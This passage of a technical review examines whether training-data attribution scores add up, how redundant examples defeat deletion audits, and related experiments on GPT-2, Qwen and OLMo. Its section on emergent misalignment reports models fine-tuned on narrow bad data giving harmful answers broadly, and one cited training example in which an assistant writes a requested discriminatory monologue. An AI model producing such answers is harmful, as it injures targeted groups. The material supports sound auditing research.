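The effects of individual training examples would not add up even if the linear approximation were perfect. The ridge example is a linear model with fixed features, and its leave-one-out effects sum to only a tenth of the group effect. The kernel view rules out interactions caused by changing features, but least squares still has interactions when features are fixed, because removing one copy of an example increases the model's error on the remaining copies.

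The effects do add up if training stops before the errors have changed much. Every step then moves the parameters by nearly the same sum of gradients, and deleting an example takes its own term out of the sum without altering the others. The ten copies show this if we drop the penalty and train the weight w from 0 in many small steps. With c copies, after training for a time s,

w = 1 − e^(−cs)

| Training time s | Weight with all ten copies | Sum of the ten leave-one-out effects, as a share of the group effect |
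|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.950 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 4% |

The model is linear in every row. The sum of the single-example effects is accurate early in training, when the model has learned only a tenth of what the copies teach, but it misses nearly all of their combined effect once the model has learned almost all of it. A behavior that a developer deliberately trains into a model, using many similar examples and enough steps for it to appear reliably, should be closer to the bottom of this table than to the top.

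The linear approximation itself fails when fine-tuning moves the parameters far enough to change the gradients. A high learning rate, many passes over the data, or a task unlike anything in pre-training can cause this. The least-squares formulas then no longer describe the interactions.

### Datamodels that include interactions

If additive scores cannot predict the outcomes, an experimenter can fit a richer function to the results from the same retrained models. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) uses kernel regression, with whole training tasks as the units. This method predicts the outcome for a new subset of tasks from the measured subsets that resemble it. With the common RBF kernel, the similarity of two subsets falls by a fixed factor for every task that only one of them contains.

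The RBF kernel allows interactions of every order but gives low-order ones more weight. If similarity falls by 20% for each group in which two subsets differ, each additional order divides a term's starting weight by nine, so a third-order term starts with about 1% of the weight of a first-order term. The regression therefore needs far more retrained models to learn an interaction among six groups than one between two.

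*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes AirRep, a method that learns how to combine the members of a group. It uses random training subsets and their measured effects to train an encoder that turns each example into a list of numbers. To score a group for a query, AirRep pools the members' numbers with weights that depend on the query, then compares the result with the query's numbers. If the weights sum to one, as they usually do in this kind of pooling, a member's share shrinks when similar examples join the group, and ten identical copies get the same score as one. This is correct for examples that are perfect substitutes but wrong for examples whose effects accumulate.

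In Dagli and colleagues' tests, AirRep had an LDS of 0.23 on Alpaca, 0.15 on Tulu and 0.21 on FLAN, all within 0.02 of STRIDE. The two methods differ in almost every respect besides pooling, so their similar scores do not show that pooling is useless. The LDS is also a poor test of pooling because the random subsets it uses rarely omit whole groups.

### A reasoning task with built-in substitutes

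Heidari and colleagues designed a task with such groups. Each question requires a chain of steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3 to a starting number. Several groups of training data teach the same step and can replace each other, while groups that teach different steps are complementary. The main experiment has 24 groups, with three interchangeable groups for each of two required steps. They trained a separate transformer from scratch on each subset of groups, so the experiment tests learned reasoning but not fine-tuning.

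The paper's own datamodels use low-rank tensors. One version is a sum of products, each with one factor per group. A factor takes one value if its group is in the training set and another if it is not. The other version, a tensor train, is the chain of small matrices that can describe alternative sources compactly. Both can represent interactions among all 24 groups with few parameters. A sum of five products has 240 parameters to fit, whereas a polynomial with every term up to third order has 2,325, more than the largest number of training subsets in the experiment.

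The table shows the datamodels' errors on new subsets after fitting to 512 or 1,024 subsets. An error of 1 means a datamodel does no better than always predicting the average. The last column, which is on a different scale, shows the error in predicting what happens when all the groups that teach one required step are removed.

| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error for removing one step's groups |
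|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Second-order polynomial | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Third-order polynomial | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Third-order polynomial with few terms | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| RBF kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely improved the linear datamodel, though it helped the other datamodels a good deal. If poor estimates had been the problem, the linear datamodel should have improved too. Its fit had nearly reached its limit, which means that A is only about one third here. Theory predicts a similar value when a model succeeds exactly if it has at least one of three groups for each of two steps. If random subsets include each group with probability one half, the best additive scores then explain 40% of the variance.

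The last column is the most relevant to an audit. It shows that fitting interactions doesn't guarantee good predictions of group removal, even when it greatly reduces the error on random subsets. The third-order polynomial with few terms has an error of 0.271 on new random subsets, compared with 0.669 for the linear datamodel, but its error is more than twice the linear datamodel's when all three groups for one step are removed. Random subsets seldom lack all three groups, so they constrain the polynomial very little in that case, and its extra terms can produce large errors.

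The tensor train did best on both tests. Its typical error was about a third of the linear datamodel's on random subsets, but about half on joint removals. The task also suits the tensor train, because the rule behind the task has the compact form described in Proposition 4. Heidari and colleagues say that a tensor train needs a suitable order of groups, which an auditor of real data may not know.

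In a smaller version with 12 groups, the tensor train's advantage also depended on what it was used for. With enough measured subsets, it was clearly the best at identifying sets of three groups that are useful only together. A third-order polynomial and an RBF kernel did about as well at ranking whole subsets by predicted performance, so one can pick a good training set without knowing how its groups interact.

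### Interactions in ordinary fine-tuning

Heidari and colleagues ran two further experiments with pre-trained models. In the first, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on different subsets of examples about sport and music facts. The table shows each datamodel's R² on new subsets, averaged over 15 splits of the subsets into fitting and test sets.

| Datamodel | R² on new subsets | Standard deviation across splits |
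|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 | 0.048 |
| Second-order polynomial | 0.565 | 0.109 |
| One sum of products | 0.668 | 0.084 |
| Ensemble of sums of products | 0.734 | 0.061 |

The linear datamodel explains more than half of the variance, and a single tensor model adds about nine percentage points. Adding all the pairwise terms does not help, either because the interactions involve more than two groups or because there are too many pairs to estimate from the available subsets. The ensemble's further gain may come from averaging rather than from modeling interactions, since averaging several fits reduces random error in almost any flexible model and the comparison has no matching ensemble for the other datamodels. Seed noise may account for some of the remaining variance.

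In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, with LoRA to sort news articles from the AG News dataset by topic. They used each datamodel to estimate the Shapley and Banzhaf values of the training groups and compared the estimates with reference values. With 128 measured subsets, the tensor train had the lowest median error of the fitted datamodels, but it was only slightly better than the linear datamodel (0.163 versus 0.170 for Banzhaf values and 0.329 versus 0.356 for Shapley values). Over the whole range of sample sizes, low-order polynomials and the RBF kernel did better than the tensor models.

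Heidari and colleagues had expected tensors to help less with sorting news by topic, since that task need not depend on particular combinations of data. Many articles each provide a little evidence about which words go with a topic, and few are essential. The reasoning task needs specific steps that the model can learn only from specific groups of data. The task on sport and music facts fell between these two, with moderate interactions, but three tasks are too few to say what is typical.

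### Conditions that favour additivity

Small, random removals are the easiest case for additive scores because they seldom take out more than one member of a cluster, such as ten copies of an example in a large training set.

| Share of the data removed at random | Exactly one copy removed | Two or more removed | All ten removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.4% | almost never |
| 20% | 27% | 62% | 1 in 10 million |
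| 50% | 1% | 99% | 1 in 1,024 |

A test that removes 1% of the training examples rarely removes more than one from such a cluster. In the ridge example, scores like MAGIC's predict the effect of removing one copy almost correctly, but their prediction for removing all ten is eleven times too small. The Gemma-2B training data could therefore still contain large redundant clusters, even though MAGIC reached 0.97 there.

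Results on instruction data suggest that this may matter in practice. In the Llama experiment of Heo and colleagues, selecting training data by additive influence scores did worse than random selection on most tasks. The pool was almost exactly the same size as Gemma-2B's training set and probably came from the same collection. Keeping only the 5% of examples with the best scores selectively removes the other 95%. The two experiments differ in model and in the quality of the scores, so estimation error could explain part of the contrast. Still, near-perfect additivity for random removals of 1% is no reason to expect it for a large, targeted change.

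Coarse targets, such as the average loss on a large test set, also make additive predictions look more accurate. Suppose the loss on each query varies between training subsets because of an additive effect shared by all queries, such as overall data quality, and an interaction specific to that query. If both have the same variance, additive scores explain at most half of the variance for a single query. Averaging over 100 queries leaves the shared effect unchanged but divides the variance of the independent interactions by 100, so additive scores can then explain 99%.

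Averaging over queries cannot explain MAGIC's result, because Ilyas and Engstrom used single queries as their targets. But such averaging could easily mislead an auditor who checks additivity on a general benchmark and then uses the scores to explain one unusual habit of the model. The auditor has to check additivity with that habit as the target, and has to include training sets that lack whole clusters of similar examples.

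## Removing the data behind a language model's behaviour

Random subsets almost never lack a whole cluster of similar examples, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an auditor deletes such a cluster. A more direct test is to rank the training examples by how responsible they seem for the behaviour, delete the highest-ranked ones, retrain the model and measure the behaviour again. Repeating this with larger deletions gives a removal curve, which plots the behaviour against the number of examples removed.

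### Reading a removal curve

The table shows three possible curves for a behaviour that depends on 100 training examples. In each case a perfect ranking puts those examples first.

| Examples removed | Additive, ten examples carry 90% of the effect | Additive, all examples equal | Copies, as in the ridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
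| 90 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An early drop in the curve means that a few examples matter a lot, and a steady decline means that many matter about equally. When the examples are copies of one another, the curve stays flat until hardly any are left. An auditor who stopped after deleting 50 copies would probably conclude that they were irrelevant.

A curve can start flat without redundancy if the ranking puts irrelevant examples first. A steady decline can also hide redundancy when the target is an average. If 100 questions each depend on their own cluster of ten copies, and the ranking lists one cluster after another, average accuracy falls in a nearly straight line even though the curve for each question is flat and then falls. It therefore helps to plot some questions separately.

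Deleting data also has side effects, so a removal curve needs the same controls as the test on a cluster of copies: random removals of equal size, a fixed number of training steps and several seeds. The auditor should also measure the behaviour before fine-tuning, because deleting fine-tuning data cannot be expected to reduce it below that level. Finally, the auditor should test an unrelated ability to check whether the deletion has damaged the model more generally.

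### Removal curves for GPT-2

Besides its test of single removals, *LoRIF* reports a removal curve for GPT-2 small on a much larger training set, 232,585 sequences of Wikipedia text. For each of ten test passages, the researchers deleted either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked sequences and retrained with three seeds. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the passage. The table gives the change in perplexity relative to the model trained on the full set.

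| Sequences removed | Share of the data | Highest-ranked removed | Lowest-ranked removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.06% | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2,325 | 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 | 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 | 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The model's ability to predict the passage drops early. Removing the first 128 sequences raises the perplexity by about 0.007 per sequence, some 45 times the rate between the 10% and 25% marks. The curve shows no sign of a flat start, but it averages over ten passages and stops at a quarter of the data. Much of what the model needs to predict a Wikipedia passage, such as ordinary English grammar, must also be in the three quarters that remain.

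The experiment has no random-removal control. It also fixes the number of passes through the data rather than the number of steps, so deleting a quarter of the sequences cuts training from about 87,000 steps to 65,000. Comparing removal of the highest-ranked sequences with removal of the lowest-ranked avoids most of these problems, because both leave the same amount of data and training. When 25% of the sequences are removed, the two results differ by 17.4 points of perplexity. Removing the lowest-ranked quarter improved the model's predictions despite the shorter training, so those sequences were, as a group, hurting performance on the passage, as their scores had indicated.

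The curve is much less useful for comparing attribution methods. The table's figures are for the paper's own method, and those for the older LoGRA method differ by at most 0.4 points. For the smallest deletion, the difference could easily be chance. These results took about 480 training runs.

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) include random removal in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. Their method reduces each training example's gradient to a shorter list of numbers, then keeps only their signs and a few scale factors. This shrinks a 162-megabyte gradient to as little as 12 kilobytes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on a smaller Wikipedia dataset, added up each training passage's influence on 50 test passages, and deleted the top 50, then the top 100, and so on up to 300. With five seeds per deletion, removing the passages their method chose raised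 perplexity more than removing those chosen by other compressed methods.

A method can win this contest without finding redundant groups. All the competitors rank single passages by their scores in the full model, so a cluster that every method misses puts none of them at a disadvantage. Using a single list for 50 test passages also means that a training passage that is essential for one of them can rank below a passage that helps all of them slightly.

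For larger models, both papers used checks that require less compute than retraining. *LoRIF* takes one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and checks whether the model's answer becomes more likely. This measures the effect of adding the examples again, which can differ greatly from the effect of deleting them. Heo, Rosser and Kim checked how closely their rankings agreed with those of EK-FAC on models of up to 32 billion parameters. On GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC's top 20 had a correlation of 0.95 with the linear datamodeling score across 28 configurations. That result is reassuring about compression, but EK-FAC also scores examples one at a time, and the datamodeling score rarely tests the loss of a whole cluster, so this check would not reveal redundant groups that EK-FAC misses.

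In a case study on OLMo-3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, *LoRIF* found that one fine-tuning example ranked first for many different sensitive queries. In that example, the assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes the discriminatory monologue the user asked for. The paper suggests replacing such answers with refusals and testing the model again. But replacing that one answer would probably change little if the data contain many others with the same pattern.

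### Rankings that miss redundant documents

Redundancy makes the ranking itself worse. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the constant value that a made-up function returns, which the model could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, each worded differently. For each fact with N documents, they measured the share of its documents that ranked in the top N.

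TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 per fact. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. The search did not get harder in any obvious way, since there were 50 facts and a random ranking would find 2% in both cases. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the usual loss. If the model predicts a token with probability p, the gradient of that loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, so at p = 0.99 it is a hundred times smaller. The model confidently predicts a fact that many documents repeat, so each of those documents can get a tiny score. The ten copies in the ridge example got small scores for the same reason.

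The other problem is that averaging scores over all the tokens in a document obscures the scores of the few that state the fact. In one model with 50 documents per fact plus the irrelevant ones, a plain product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. On a separate set of facts, the log-odds gradient also improved results on delete-and-retrain tests by a factor of up to 4.9.

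For an auditor, a partly correct ranking of redundant documents may be nearly as bad as a useless one. If EK-FAC's top 50 includes 45% of the 50 responsible documents, deleting that top 50 leaves about 28 of the responsible ones. If the responsible documents acted like the copies in the ridge example, the target would fall only from 0.980 to 0.966. The log-odds repair gives the auditor a better list of documents to delete, but the sum of their scores may still differ from the effect of deleting them all.

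A simple search for matching words did well throughout because each invented fact included distinctive names or attributes. An auditor looking for the training examples behind a model's flattery would have no distinctive words to search for.

### Deleting text related to memorised addresses

Names make good search terms for personal data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) used them to decide what to delete. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each exactly once. At regular points in training, they prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and recorded which of these addresses it wrote.

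The model did not output some addresses at the first checkpoint after training on them, but did at a later one, after training on other text. For each of 177 such addresses, the researchers took the data the model had trained on just before it output the address, deleted every sequence that contained names from the address, and retrained from the previous checkpoint. After retraining, the model still output only 10 of the 177 addresses.

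That is a 94% reduction, but many of the addresses might have disappeared after any change to the data. In a separate experiment with four addresses, the researchers replaced the later training text with entirely new text, seven times for each address. The model still produced the address in 36% of the trials. At that rate, about 63 of the 177 would have survived a complete change of data, so 63 is a fairer comparison than 177, though four addresses are few to base an estimate on. Deleting equally many random sequences would be a better control. More than 63 addresses might well survive that, because most of the data would stay in place. The matching names made a large difference under either comparison.

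The trials with fresh text are also evidence of redundancy. Whenever the model produced an address in these trials, it did so without any of the original later text, so other sequences must have been able to substitute for that text. Deleting the original sequences one at a time could easily have shown no effect.

Removing some people's data also exposed other people's. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address that the model had written, fine-tuned the original GPT-2-XL again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts. The new model didn't write the deleted addresses, but it wrote others that the previous model hadn't. They needed four rounds before the prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

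Seed noise does not seem to explain this. The researchers also trained five new models on the full data, and in all five comparisons the models trained after a deletion output more new addresses than the full-data models did. These addresses had been easy for the original model to predict, so it was probably already close to generating them.

Adding data could have a similar effect. When the researchers doubled the number of addresses in the training set, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Part of the increase came from addresses already in the set. In 41 of 45 comparisons, they could extract more of the original addresses from a model trained on more addresses. This experiment drew words at random from the model's most likely choices, whereas the deletion experiment always took the most likely word, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger in practice. Both experiments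 show that the risk to one person depends on other people's data. After the first round of deletion, an auditor who checked only the deleted addresses would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

### Filtering out misaligned examples

Training data is harder to search for a broad habit than for a name. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow field makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over each of four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school arithmetic. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" they were.

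The researchers ranked the training examples with four methods, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained:

- The influence function used the fine-tuned model's most evil answers as its target.
- Concept Influence used the same formula, but its target was how strongly the model's internal activations point in a direction associated with evil.
- Projection Difference measured how much further a training answer points in that direction than the original model's own answer to the same prompt.
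- Vector Filter measured only the training answer.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the evil score on all four datasets, and Concept Influence worked best on each. Projection Difference and Vector Filter beat the influence function on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. On arithmetic, Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, but it was about 20 times faster than Concept Influence, which needs gradients.

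These are good results for finding data to delete, but a limited test of additivity. A perfect ranking would put all the misaligned examples in the top half, so deleting that half would leave only harmless data, however the misaligned examples interact. Smaller deletions are more informative, but they also change the mixture as well as the size of the dataset. Deleting 20% of the data, all of it misaligned, lowers the misaligned share from 50% to 37.5%, while a random deletion would leave it at 50%.

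Kowal and colleagues also trained models on only the highest-ranked examples. The top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than the whole dataset did. With insecure code, the full dataset gave a score of about 1, which left little behaviour to remove, while the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times as high. Half of the dataset was harmless, so even the top 20% can include at most two fifths of the misaligned examples. A minority of the misaligned examples is therefore enough to produce the behaviour when the harmless half is absent. Deleting that minority may not end the behaviour, because the remaining misaligned examples may be enough too.

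In a further experiment on the opinions dataset, the researchers deleted data by concept. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features people can often name, and removed all the examples in which the most influential features were active. Concept Influence again lowered the evil score more than the influence function did, most clearly when they deleted between 25% and 80% of the data. The groups were large, with the top fifth of concepts covering about 70% of the examples for Concept Influence and about 50% for the influence function.

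They also tried real post-training data, the English part of OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and the score on a conversation test from 38 to 67. When they fine-tuned on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest, the evil score was 0.8 and the conversation score was still 67.

The conversation score shows how redundant the examples were. Deleting 95% of them did not lower the score, although deleting all of them would lower it by 29 points. The lower evil score is harder to interpret. Training on less data generally went with lower evil scores in this experiment, so a random 5% of the examples might also have scored below 2.3. The result was also the best from all the settings tried, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is.

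### When the behaviour survives

If a behaviour persists after a deletion, the ranking may have missed the responsible examples, or the model may have had the behaviour before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, already scored about 5 for sycophancy before Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned it, so a score of 5 after a deletion would not be evidence that responsible examples remained in the fine-tuning data.

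Checking a ranking properly requires knowing in advance which data the behaviour depends on. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore remove a group of examples first. They train one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any examples of a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. If only the first model handles the property correctly, the removed examples must have mattered. The researchers then test whether influence functions rank those examples highly.

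They find that the top-ranked examples are relevant on average but do not always contain the property, and that the kind of relevance varies with the property, the method and the size of the model. Deleting these examples could therefore leave many of the responsible ones in place. They also cite a study of much larger models in which documents supporting a fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. Their test should be easier than many audits, because they chose properties that seem to depend on specific examples rather than on interactions between them.

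A behaviour can also survive the removal of its direct examples because the model infers it from related data. In work reviewed by Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus and found that models still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. By contrast, Oba and colleagues found that models learned invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. For facts, the review cites evidence from deletion that the texts mentioning both entities do not fully account for what a model knows. When a model learns from related data, even a complete list of direct examples would omit some of the data behind the behaviour.

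A second experiment helps tell these explanations apart. The auditor trains the original model on only the deleted examples, as Kowal and colleagues did with their top-ranked ones. If the original model lacked the behaviour, the experiment has four possible outcomes.

| | Deleted examples alone produce the behaviour | Deleted examples alone do not |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour ends after the deletion | The deletion probably removed its main source | The behaviour needs these examples together with others |
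| Behaviour survives the deletion | The remaining data contain substitutes | The ranking probably chose the wrong examples |

An auditor who gets the bottom-left outcome should delete more examples, and one who gets the bottom-right outcome should try a different ranking. Both experiments need a random set of the same size for comparison. A set can also fail to produce the behaviour just because it is too small, so the auditor should train on it for as many steps as the original run before ruling it out.

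Developers who fine-tune on a mixture of datasets can run the same tests on whole datasets, which usually have effects large enough to measure. But this is still leave-one-out if they remove one dataset at a time, and overlapping datasets can hide each other's effects. For example, a model might score 40 on a maths test without any maths data, 60 with either of two maths datasets, and 61 with both. Removing either dataset lowers the score by only one point, so a developer who tested only single removals might judge both nearly worthless, drop them, and lose 21 points. A mixture of 20 datasets has 190 pairs to test, but the developer can start with datasets that cover the same skill. These may include general chat data, which can contain maths questions.
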